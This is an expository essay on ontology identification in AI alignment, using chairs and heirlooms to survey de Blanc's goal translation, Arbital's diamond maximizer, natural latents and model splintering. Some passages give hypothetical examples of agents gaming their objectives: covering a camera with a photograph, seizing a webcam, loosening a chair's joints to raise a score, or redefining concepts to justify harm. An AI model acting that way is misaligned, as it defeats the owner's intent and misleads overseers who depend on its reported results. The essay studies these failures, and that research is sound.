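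The objection is correct about what the study measured, but later experiments suggest that the conflict exists. Dranseika (2024), in *Two Ships of Theseus*, ran five studies in which people could choose "both" or "neither". Each had between 97 and 135 participants, all native English speakers from Britain or the United States. "Both" was the most common answer in every study, at 44% to 71%, while "neither" never exceeded 7%. In some of the studies, the "both" option said that there is "a sense in which" each boat is Drifter, which is easy to agree with. But 44% still chose "both" when it meant feeling inclined to call each boat Drifter.

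Dranseika then made everyone choose one boat, and the majority depended on the story. When the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% chose the renewed boat, close to the result of the larger study. When they wanted it for a maritime museum, the split was exactly even. In a shorter story about enthusiasts who rebuild an old ship from its stored parts, 68% chose the rebuilt ship. There was no sign that people consistently rank either history or material above the other. In an experiment by Marchak and Hall, who acted out the replacement with simple three-part toys in front of their participants, almost every adult chose the toy with the old parts.

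Some of Dranseika's participants also mentioned the years John had spent using the boat and working on it. One who chose "both" wrote that the renewed boat had "lived the life of John's boat". An heirloom chair could similarly count as the same chair if the family had kept using it over the years of repairs.

### Should these judgments count for anything?

Rose thinks metaphysicians should ignore people's judgments about persistence. The argument starts from the finding that people judge even rocks by their function. Rocks have no purpose, so these judgments seem to rest on a view of nature as an agent that makes things for reasons, which science abandoned long ago. Rose argues that judgments that depend on a false theory are not evidence, just as testimony is worthless if the witness has a lunatic view of the subject. On this argument, conflict with common sense does not count against a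 theory of persistence.

To support the claim about nature, Rose gave 100 people a story about a glowing rock that breaks into three pieces, and asked how far they agreed that "Nature is driven to preserve things". Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to say that the rock had survived. Rose's argument also requires philosophers to be free of the error, since otherwise their own theories would be suspect too. To show that they are, Rose cites work by the psychologist Deborah Kelemen and colleagues, who asked people to judge statements such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". With no time pressure, students accepted 45% of such unscientific statements, professional scientists 15% and academics in the humanities 21%.

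Rose and Schaffer make the same argument about parts and wholes. They compare common sense about them to untutored beliefs about how objects move, which nobody treats as an objection to Newton. Of the three researchers who wrote the four studies on purpose and value, only two accept this argument.

The survey about nature supports the argument less than it seems to. If people relied on function because they see nature as purposeful, function should have mattered more to those who agreed with the statement, but Rose found no reliable difference of that kind. Those who agreed were more inclined to say that the rock survived, whether or not it still glowed, as one would expect of people who think that nature preserves things. A larger sample might have revealed a difference.

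The argument is also much weaker for chairs than for rocks. Somebody made the chair for sitting, so a person who thinks it has a purpose is not making a mistake about nature. Rose could answer that function had about the same effect on judgments about boats and rocks, which suggests that the same habit of thought produces both. But that habit could be reliable for things people make even if it is unreliable for things they find. And if people use function as a clue to hidden changes, as Zeng and Rips suggest, their judgments track something real.

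This matters little to an agent that has to do what a speaker meant. Rose's conclusion is about which theories metaphysicians should accept, but a false theory can still determine what someone is asking for. A guest who believes that the sun goes round the earth and asks for a call at sunrise should still get the call at sunrise. Likewise, if an owner uses "the heirloom" for whichever chair still works as the family's chair, the agent should save that chair, even if philosophers would reject the owner's reasons.

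A mistaken belief does matter if the owner would withdraw the request after learning the truth. Suppose an owner asks the agent to keep a stone because they believe it cures eczema, but it has never cured anything. The owner may no longer want the stone, or may still want it because it was a gift. The agent should report what it knows and let the owner decide.

People's answers vary, which is a bigger problem for the agent than their bad metaphysics. Most people in most countries chose the renewed boat, but more than a third did not, and introducing a museum or a handful of toys changed the result. Many people accept both answers until someone makes them choose. A survey can therefore give the agent a reasonable first guess about a stranger, but it is a poor substitute for knowing whether this owner sits on the heirloom every day or only displays it.

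Scoring the agent by majority opinion would also be risky. Rose's results suggest that people would be more likely to call the rebuilt chair the heirloom if the renewed one collapsed whenever someone sat on it. An agent that found the rebuilt chair easier to protect could then raise its score by loosening a few of the renewed chair's joints.

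## What happens to a goal about objects when the agent's model of the world changes?

Suppose the owner and the agent have settled every case so far, including which chair is the heirloom and how badly a chair can break before it stops counting. They had to write their agreement in terms that the agent's world model contains, such as "chair", "leg" and "seat". If the agent learns a more accurate model that lacks those terms, this ontological crisis could leave the agreement with nothing to apply to.

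De Blanc describes an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer tell which outcomes are good. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain available whatever model it uses. But the readings are only a proxy for what the designer wants, and the agent may try to manipulate them. For example, an agent that had to keep its camera showing four chairs could hang a photograph of four chairs in front of the lens.

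### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's method translates the goal from the old model into the new one. Both models have a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent then gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ lists the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A lists the probability of each reading given the new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

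The translation is a map, φ, that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. If U₀ gives the utility of each old state, the utility of a new state s is

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) U₀(r)

where φ(r | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state r. A new state that corresponds to a good old state with probability 0.5, and otherwise to a worthless one, gets half the good state's utility.

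De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to this. The method therefore searches for both φ and a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, and the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in reverse, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings.

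A standard measure of how far one set of probabilities, q, is from another, p, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 when p and q are the same, and large when q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. For two matrices, the method adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

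The terms with T compare predictions about what actions do, and the terms with A compare predictions about sensor readings.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best maps by starting from random values and making small changes until none gave an improvement. The search could stop at several different maps, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result. The table shows this map, the utilities it gives for the original goal, and the utilities it would give if the goal were to stand on the third of the four squares.

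| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, and the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor. With the other goal, it would go to the fourth of the five squares, which is correct if the designer wanted it one step from the right end but wrong if the designer wanted the third square from the left. These were the same square in the old corridor, so the designer had no reason to say which description mattered.

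Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, changes the example so that even the original goal becomes ambiguous. The agent discovers that its corridor is one row of a grid, and that another row, which it cannot enter, extends one square further to the right. The agent can still reach the end of its own row, but it is no longer clear that this is "the right end".

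De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to a certain class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. It also does not cover agents that get new sensors, models with time steps of different lengths, or continuous quantities. De Blanc suggests an alternative: the designer assigns utilities to only some states of a single model, and the agent generalizes to the rest. In the workshop, the designer might score a whole chair and a pile of ash, and leave the agent to work out the value of half a chair.

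### Translating a goal about chairs

Suppose the old model has two states, "chair" with a utility of 1 and "no chair" with a utility of 0, and the new model adds a chair with a cracked leg. De Blanc's map gives each new state a probability of matching each old state, and these probabilities must add up to 1. The agent therefore has to count the cracked chair as a chair, as no chair, or as a mixture of the two, and cannot conclude that the old goal doesn't cover it.

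The result also depends on the agent's sensors. If the agent has only a camera, a cracked chair gives nearly the same readings as a sound one, so it will probably get a utility close to 1. If the agent tests chairs by pressing on their seats, a cracked chair may behave more like an empty patch of floor and get a utility close to 0. The owner's reasons for wanting chairs should determine the cracked chair's utility, but they have no effect on the calculation.

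Goals about a particular object, such as an heirloom chair, are harder to carry over to a new model. If the heirloom and a plain chair look and behave alike, swapping their names throughout the old model changes none of its predictions, so the quantity to be minimized is the same whether the map matches the heirloom with itself or with the plain chair. A scratch on the heirloom would distinguish the two, but the goal would then depend on the scratch, which a replica could share.

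### Why diamond is easier than a chair

A simpler goal makes it easier to see what goes wrong when the model changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Unlike happiness or justice, diamond seems to have an exact physical definition, so nobody has to explain human values to the agent. According to Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, other simplifying assumptions, such as that the agent doesn't have to reason about itself, leave ontology identification as probably the main difficulty.

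An early version of this definition required three neighboring carbon atoms, which describes graphite, until a reader pointed out that the number should be four. The corrected version still isn't exact. Each molecule of neopentane, a flammable gas, has one carbon atom with four carbon neighbors, so a fifth of the gas's carbon counts as diamond. This would not matter much to a maximizer, because it could do far better by making real diamond.

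The goal is about an amount, which makes it easier than any goal about chairs. To decide whether an atom counts, the agent only has to examine the atom and its neighbors. It doesn't need to know where one diamond ends and the next begins. Cutting a one-centimeter cube of diamond in half leaves the atoms along the cut with too few neighbors to count, but lowers the score by only about one part in 50 million.

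An agent with a goal about chairs has to find much more in its new model. It needs boundaries to know which wood belongs to which chair, and some notion of function to distinguish a chair from a stack of the same planks. To find the heirloom, it also needs a history, because examining the wood as it is now would not reveal who used to sit there.

An agent can easily lose track of an object's history when its model changes. Suppose the agent finds a model that predicts everything it will observe from the present arrangement of matter. It could then discard its records of the past to save memory without making its predictions worse. But if someone had made a perfect replica of the heirloom, the agent could no longer tell the two apart.

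### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital first considers giving the goal to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computer program that might predict its sensor readings and rewards from its actions. It relies most on simple programs that have predicted well so far, and takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. One of these programs might contain a detailed simulation of the real world, but a designer would not know where in the program to look for diamonds. Rewarding AIXI when its webcam shows diamonds would not help, because it could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures of them.

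The article then restricts the agent to hypotheses in which the universe is made entirely of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. These hypotheses all represent a carbon atom the same way, as a type-6 item with a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function can therefore count the type-6 items whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 items.

This agent can find diamond in all its hypotheses, but none correctly describes the real universe, where atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it must explain them with classical atoms. The simplest explanation would probably be that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside this computer. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do in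 our universe as a result.

Letting the agent consider quantum hypotheses would not be enough to fix this. The agent compares actions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) U(h, a)

Here P(h) is the probability of hypothesis h, and U(h, a) is the utility of taking action a if h is true. If nothing in a quantum universe counts as a type-6 item under the utility function, U(h, a) is 0 for every action, and the hypothesis doesn't affect what the agent does. An agent that was 99.9999% sure it lived in a quantum universe would base all its decisions on the one-in-a-million chance that it didn't. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon atoms.

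The workshop's agent could likewise become indifferent to all four chairs after learning that they consist of wood fibers.

### Rebinding the goal

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would conclude that a carbon atom is made of six protons plus neutrons and electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem. Rebinding a utility function means attaching its terms to things in the new model so that the agent can score outcomes again. The article reports that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for this. De Blanc's map is a partial exception. It rebinds the goal in the corridor but would not work for a model of the universe.

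Agents would probably face this problem well before they discovered any new physics. A practical agent would not model everything as atoms. It might represent an airplane's wings as wings when working on aerodynamics, and think about atoms only when doing chemistry. It might also reorganize its model just to save computing time, for example by storing furniture as surfaces instead of lists of parts. A utility function that identified chairs as lists with a seat and four legs would then match nothing.

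Arbital suggests several ways for an agent to find its objects again:

- **By description.** The agent searches the new model for anything with the right structure, such as atoms that each bind to four others of the same kind.
- **By cause.** The agent looks for whatever caused a set of pictures that people labeled "diamond".
- **By asking.** The agent asks its programmers when it finds more than one candidate.

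To ask its programmers about the diamonds, the agent has to find the programmers in its new model. If it defined them as things made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to identify either them or the diamonds. Searching by cause is ambiguous, because the cause of a photograph of a chair could be the chair, the light reflected from it, or the carpenter who made it.

A partly successful rebinding may be worse than a complete failure. Pärnpuu reproduces a ranking by the researcher Stuart Armstrong of the ways an agent's utility function could go wrong. Armstrong rated the danger as low if the utility function became completely scrambled and the agent could not influence it. He rated the danger as greatest if a lot of noise was added to the utility function, because people would find it hard to detect. An owner would soon notice if an agent stopped looking after chairs, but could take much longer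 to notice if it began counting a few crates as chairs.

### One kind, many physical forms

How hard it is to rebind a goal depends on how the old categories relate to the new ones. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is really a group of problems that need different methods. In the easiest cases a bridge law connects each category in the old model with exactly one category in the new model. The thesis describes this with a scheme from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which S stands for the old categories and P for the new ones:

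- Old law: S₁ → S₂
- Bridge laws: S₁ ↔ P₁ and S₂ ↔ P₂
- New law: P₁ → P₂

For example, S₁ could be "is a diamond" and S₂ "scratches glass", while P₁ and P₂ describe the same properties in terms of atoms. An agent that knew the bridge law for diamond could replace "diamond" with P₁ wherever it appeared in the goal.

"Chair" has no bridge law like this because chairs are multiply realizable, meaning that many different physical structures can be chairs. A physical definition would have to be an open-ended list, such as "a flat seat on four wooden legs, or a padded seat on a steel column, or a single piece of molded plastic, and so on".

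Pärnpuu's own examples come from psychology and genetics. Different patterns of brain activity can be the same kind of pain, and different combinations of genes can give people blue eyes. An agent that knew only one of these combinations would not realize there was a problem. Similarly, an agent that had seen only the workshop's four wooden chairs might learn the rule "a flat seat on four wooden legs", which would work until someone delivered a plastic chair.

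Watching what people sit on can help the agent, although it would then have to exclude crates and tables. Pärnpuu thinks a more general solution would require the agent to understand the theory behind its categories. For chairs, this means knowing what makes something a chair, and philosophers disagree about how much depends on function, form or the maker's intention. An agent does not have to resolve that dispute if its owner only wants somewhere to sit, but it does need to know that this is what the owner wants.

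The hardest cases in the thesis are changes between theories whose concepts have no logical connection. Pärnpuu follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who argued that the word "mass" does not mean the same in Einstein's physics as in Newton's. The difference hardly matters in practice for a goal to keep 20 kg of matter, because two theories can define a word in incompatible ways and still make the same predictions about everything the owner would care about. If 20 kg of wood burns in a sealed chamber, the mass stays the same in Newton's theory, while in Einstein's it falls by about four micrograms as the heat escapes.

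Some categories should be dropped when the model changes. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval engineer who wants to end disease and builds a machine to eliminate witches. Once the machine learns that witches don't cause disease, it should go back to the purpose behind the goal. Finding whatever most resembles a witch in the new model would be a disaster.

### Carbon-14 and the sawn chair

Even when an old category has an obvious counterpart in the new model, the agent may have to choose what the new category includes. Most carbon atoms have six protons and six neutrons. Carbon-14 has two extra neutrons, which make it heavier, but it forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that knew nothing about neutrons had no reason to ask whether diamond made of carbon-14 was as good as any other diamond. Once it has a nuclear model, any precise definition of "carbon" will settle the question by including or excluding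 carbon-14.

Arbital argues that whether carbon-14 should count toward diamond is a question of value. The agent could know everything about carbon-14 and still not know whether to care about it. It might exclude carbon-14 if it wanted diamond to last for a million years, because half of any carbon-14 decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, but might include it if it cared only about how the atoms are bonded now. The choice also affects how ordinary diamonds score, because about one carbon atom in 90 is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons instead of the usual six. If an atom counted only when it and its four neighbors each had exactly six neutrons, a typical diamond's score would fall by about 5%.

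The earlier chimpanzee example raises the same question about the category "person", even for someone who knows every fact about chimpanzees' brains. Pärnpuu adds that people's categories change. In societies with slavery, many people did not count slaves as persons, and a machine built to follow their usage would now seem monstrous. An agent therefore can't always find the right boundary of a category by observing how people currently use the word.

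The workshop's agent faces a choice like this when its new model describes chairs as assemblies of parts. It could define a chair as a seat joined to enough legs to stand on, or as a complete set of parts that a carpenter once made into a chair. Both definitions cover the four whole chairs. But a seat from one chair joined to the legs of another is a chair only under the first definition, and the mover's heap of parts is a chair only under the second. The definitions predict the behavior of wood equally well, so the agent can't choose between them by testing its model.

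This makes the translation harder to automate. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that would learn to translate human concepts from a limited set of examples. If a correct translation depends on human values, it is unclear where the method would get information about those values. A comment on the post points out that people often learn the boundaries of someone else's concept from very few examples, and can tell when another person has understood. But people also have similar needs and bodies. A child learning the word "chair" already knows what it is like to want to sit down, and a new kind of agent might not.

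Arbital suggests rebinding clear cases separately from handling edge cases. The agent could translate "chair" to cover the four whole chairs and exclude ash, and ask the owner about sawn chairs and heaps of parts. This seems the most practical approach, provided the agent can recognize an edge case and wait for an answer.

### Is the problem an artifact of the example?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in comments on Arbital's article that the difficulty comes from the toy example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify what diamond is within it. Christiano considers this approach an obvious dead end for real goals, and nearly as obvious a one for diamond. He argued that an agent that learned what "programmer" meant from experience could use the same ability to work out what the word means under a new physical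 theory, so its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed.

Christiano seems right about hand-written definitions. Someone who thought that fire was a substance and then learned that it is a chemical reaction would still easily recognize the next fire. Later proposals also rely on learning. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, for example, starts with a model that has already learned many concepts from large amounts of data, then trains the agent to value diamonds.

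However, learning does not settle what the agent should value. A thousand photographs of whole chairs labeled "chair" fit both definitions above, so an agent cannot learn from them which definition the owner would want for a heap of parts. The agent's concept will still extend to the heap in some way, and the designer may not find out how until the agent acts on it. Christiano also accepted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem, and objected mainly to this way of describing it.

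A very capable agent also might not keep concepts that correspond to human ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post, puts the chance that Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view is basically correct at roughly 10–20%. Christiano's reply works best if that view is wrong, because an agent can adjust its beliefs about what "chair" refers to only if its new model contains something suitable.

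### Categories chosen for a purpose

Christiano and Arbital both treat a change of model as something that happens to the agent, which must then recover its goal. Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT, proposed a different approach in a 2020 talk, drawing on Madhyamaka, a school of Buddhist philosophy that denies that anything is ultimately real. On this view, facts are true only by convention, and no way of dividing up the world is uniquely correct. But some ways relieve suffering better than others, and Buddhist practice aims partly to adopt those.

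Xuan compared this to conceptual engineering, a movement in Western philosophy whose supporters revise concepts to serve particular ends. An agent could likewise adopt a new way of representing the world because it served the agent's goals, then reconsider those goals in the new terms, and repeat the process. Xuan acknowledged that nobody yet had a theory of when to make such changes or how to restate the goals afterwards.

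The proposal suits chairs better than diamonds. In the earlier example, the museum and the restaurant can agree about the wood and still count a cracked chair differently. If the owner wants somewhere to sit, the agent should use categories that distinguish sound legs from cracked ones, but if the goal is to preserve the grandparent's chair, it needs categories that track where each part came from.

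One response to the talk was alarm that a powerful agent might do something terrible and then change its concepts to justify it, much as the workshop's agent might declare four logs to be chairs. This objection is serious if the agent chooses categories to raise its own score, but much less serious if it chooses them to suit the owner's purposes and cannot change them without permission. In the second case, the agent must already understand those purposes, so Xuan explains what should guide the rebinding but not how to carry it out.

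Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Xuan that he doubted changes of ontology deserve special concern. Shah saw them as one form of a broader failure, in which a system that behaved well in training behaves badly in unfamiliar conditions or turns out to pursue the wrong goal. Shah thought researchers mainly need a general method for building systems that carry out a task as people meant it. Another participant replied that all of AI alignment could be seen as a problem of changing ontologies. Shah agreed that many problems could be seen that way, but suspected that other descriptions would be more useful for solving them.

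An advantage of Shah's view is that a general solution would also cover chairs. If an agent reliably did what the owner meant by "look after the chairs", it would not need a separate procedure for each change in its model. But designers would also need to test the agent after its model changes, which they might overlook. They would naturally test it with unfamiliar furniture or in another workshop. An agent could pass those tests and still fail in the original workshop, with the same four chairs, after reorganizing its model overnight.

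## Can an agent learn a concept of an object that stays fixed as its model changes?

Designers would worry less about an agent reorganizing its model if they knew that certain concepts had to survive the change. Researchers have looked for such concepts among latent variables, which a model includes to explain its observations but which no sensor records directly. For example, if a camera records colors and brightness, the chair and the strength of the glue in its joints are latent variables that the agent infers from them.

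### Goals about things nobody observes directly

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that people's values concern latent variables in their own models of the world. The owner of a chair wants it to be sound, not just to look sound. But a latent variable in someone's model may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth imagines a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI trying to help this person should do.

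The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. It arises even if the agent's model never changes, because the person and the agent have different models from the start. The agent may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not define the things the person cares about.

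Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and learns from their rankings. People rank a world low if they see mass graves in its news, so the AI may learn to keep killings out of the news. An agent that learned from photographs of the workshop could similarly learn to polish rotten chairs. If the AI asked people to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the results, which someone from a premodern society could hardly do for genetic engineering.

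Some latent variables seem to correspond to something real. Trees, for example, are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and Wentworth thinks even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others.

### Two conditions for a concept that carries over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turned this idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives the conditions under which Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses. Bob could be Alice after her model changes.

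Let X₁, …, Xₙ be observations of the parts of something, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ). Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at another.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i.

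The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any small region, and given the temperature, the motion of molecules in one region provides no information about the motion of molecules in a distant one.

Many concepts meet only a weaker form of the second condition, in which any large enough group of parts reveals Λ. For example, one roll of a loaded die reveals little about its bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* notes that the condition for single parts is stronger than the one in earlier posts on the subject.

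### Reading a chair's design from three legs

Suppose a chairmaker uses either round or square front legs, and either straight or curved back legs. The two front legs always match, and so do the two back legs, so there are four possible designs. You can tell the design from any three legs, because they include at least one from the front and one from the back. A single leg shows only half of the design. If knots, scratches and small measurement errors vary independently from leg to leg, the legs are independent given the design.

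Now suppose the agent adopts a model that has no variable for the design. It has some other latent variable, M, such as the settings of the chairmaker's machines, and the legs are independent given M too. The following argument shows that M must still determine the design:

1. Pick one value of M, and take any two sets of four legs that are possible given that value.
2. Because the legs are independent given M, any mixture of the two sets is possible as well.
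3. Change the first set into the second by swapping one leg at a time. Each swap leaves three legs in place, and those three fix the design, so the design stays the same.
4. After four swaps, every leg is different but the design is not. All the sets that are possible given this value of M therefore share one design.

This resembles the plank-by-plank argument about the ship of Theseus, but it causes no trouble here because the conclusion is only that the first and last sets have the same design, not that they are the same object.

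Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires each part alone to reveal the variable, but it also applies to the chair if the agent treats the two left legs as one part and the two right legs as the other. Each side has a front leg and a back leg, so either side reveals the whole design. Dividing the legs into front and back would not work, because the front legs reveal nothing about the shape of the back ones.

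The theorem's converse also holds, so only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use a complete description of the left legs as his latent variable, since the left and right legs are trivially independent given everything about the left ones. If Alice's variable must be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of the left legs alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of the right legs alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

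Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, and someone who has seen one batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the result of the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits, so a concept that nearly meets the conditions loses little information in translation.

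### What the theorem assumes

The two models must make the same predictions about the chosen observations and divide them into the same parts. Each model's latent variables must also account for every connection between the parts. These are strong assumptions for an agent that is learning. If it discovers that woodworm in one leg tends to spread to the others, its predictions about the legs change, and the design no longer accounts for all the connections between them. The design and the state of the infestation together might account for them, but Wentworth and Lorell warn that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

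Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the new model contains the information, not that the agent can easily find it. If M is a list of the positions of trillions of atoms, the design is a function of M, but the agent still has to work out which function. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate must still match words to natural latents, which is hard.

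### A design is not a chair

The heirloom and an exact replica have the same design, so the agent can't use a concept of the design to decide which one to save. De Blanc's maps between models similarly couldn't distinguish two chairs that look and behave alike.

The agent could instead look for a natural latent across time, treating the heirloom this year and the heirloom next year as the two parts. The pattern of its wood grain might qualify, because either year's chair reveals it. This would distinguish the heirloom from the three plain chairs, but not from a replica that copied the grain. If a carpenter replaces all the wood and someone builds a second chair from the original wood, the second chair has the old grain but the renewed one has the unbroken history, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of these the owner cares about.

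The agent also cannot use the design to count chairs. If someone saws a chair down the middle from front to back, each half has one front leg and one back leg, which is enough to reveal the whole design. An agent that counted separate objects with a recognizable design would therefore count two chairs. The redundancy that lets the agent recognize a damaged chair also makes the design a poor test of whether the chair is whole.

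The kind "chair" is harder still. Another essay titled *Natural Latents* uses dogs to explain why. Dogs usually have four legs, but any particular dog might have three, so nobody can learn the general properties of dogs from one animal. Large groups are a better source, for chairs as well as dogs. An agent would probably get much the same idea of what chairs are like from either of two big furniture stores. But knowing that chairs usually hold a person doesn't settle whether one that can't is still a chair.

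*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural latents for using too narrow a set of examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. The workshop supports this criticism, because a chair's design, the kind "chair" and one particular chair are different concepts, and each requires the agent to divide its observations into different parts.

### When form and function come apart

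Stuart Armstrong considers the opposite possibility, that a concept will break. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he calls it "model splintering" when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. His example from physics is the ether, a substance physicists once believed in and later dropped from their theories.

Everyday concepts can splinter because they often combine several features that usually occur together. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes happiness as a bundle of correlated features, including a sense of well-being, certain brain chemicals, genuine smiles and a tendency to say "I am happy" in surveys. A goal that mentions happiness becomes unclear if a drug produces the smiles without the well-being.

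The workshop's chairs have both a form and a function. Suppose an agent learns what to value from sound chairs, which score 1, and piles of ash, which score 0. Woodworm then hollows out one chair. It looks the same but would collapse if someone sat on it.

| Rule the agent might have learned | Sound chair | Ash | Hollow chair | Crate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the form of a chair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
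| It can hold a person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The average of the two | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules fit the training examples perfectly, and so does any other weighted average. The hollow chair's score equals the weight on form, so the examples are consistent with any score from 0 to 1.

The same splintering could occur without any change to the chairs. An agent with only a camera might have a single feature, "chair". If someone adds a pressure sensor, the agent may discover that one of the chairs has been hollow all along. But the new feature would cause no trouble if the sensor showed that every object with the form of a chair could hold a person, because the rules would still agree on which objects are chairs.

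Armstrong suggests that an agent should become cautious, or ask for help, when reasonable extensions of its goal conflict. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which extensions are reasonable, because there is always a contrived rule that conflicts with the others, such as "count every chair except the one by the door". Armstrong considers only simple rules, but which rules are simple depends on the features in the agent's model. Asking also works only if the owner has an answer. An owner who wants somewhere to sit can immediately answer a question about the hollow chair, but one who has never thought about whether the heirloom's appearance or its use matters more may have no answer.

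### Does every case need an answer?

An agent can ask about an unclear case only if it recognizes that the case is unclear. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that no automatic method could safely extend a human concept after learning only from easy cases. The essay imagines a method that examines the internal calculations of an AI system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People provide the answers to the easy cases. The method must then meet two requirements:

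- **Safety:** it never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- **Generalization:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy ones.

If the method meets both, that "yes" must be correct, so its designers can add the case to the easy ones and run the method again. If it kept finding new cases, it might eventually answer all of them, including some so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts first. Those revisions depend on people's values, which the training answers contain no information about. The essay concludes that such a method is probably impossible, but it doesn't formally prove this or show that repeating the method would reach every case.

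The commenter who would leave open the case of a dismantled and rebuilt diamond added that a planner could still look for plans that lead to a clear "yes". In the workshop, the agent would carry a chair through the door in one piece if it could, so it would not have to decide whether a heap of parts is a chair. Another commenter pointed out that the argument seems to start by excluding questions without objective answers, such as whether a diamond is still in the vault after someone grinds it to dust, but later requires the method to answer such questions.

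Someone else suggested that the method could learn when to stop while knowing little about people's values beyond what the easy cases show. The reply was a counterexample in which a pet dog is turned into its own mirror image. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Rotating the dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond, so you can't tell from geometry alone which changes matter. Most chairs could also be mirrored safely, but the change might matter to a right-handed student if the chair had a writing surface on one side.

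The commenters seem right that a goal need not settle every case, and the essay's argument fails if the method can stop when only ambiguous cases remain. But the dog example shows how a method could return a confident "yes" without detecting that the case was unclear. A planner also can't always find an option with a clear outcome. If the heirloom is too wide for the only safe exit from a burning workshop, the agent can saw it in half or leave it to burn. It needs to know which the owner would prefer, but can choose without deciding whether the two halves are still the heirloom.

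### Training an agent to want diamonds

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposed training an agent to make diamonds without defining "diamond" exactly. After the model has learned about the world, its trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, a shiny white object or five chairs. Turner expected the training to attach the agent's motivation to its existing concept of diamond, because few other simple concepts would separate the rewarded cases from the rest. The agent would then steer towards typical diamonds. Turner wanted it to make a lot of diamonds, which is less demanding than the diamond maximizer's task of making as many as possible.

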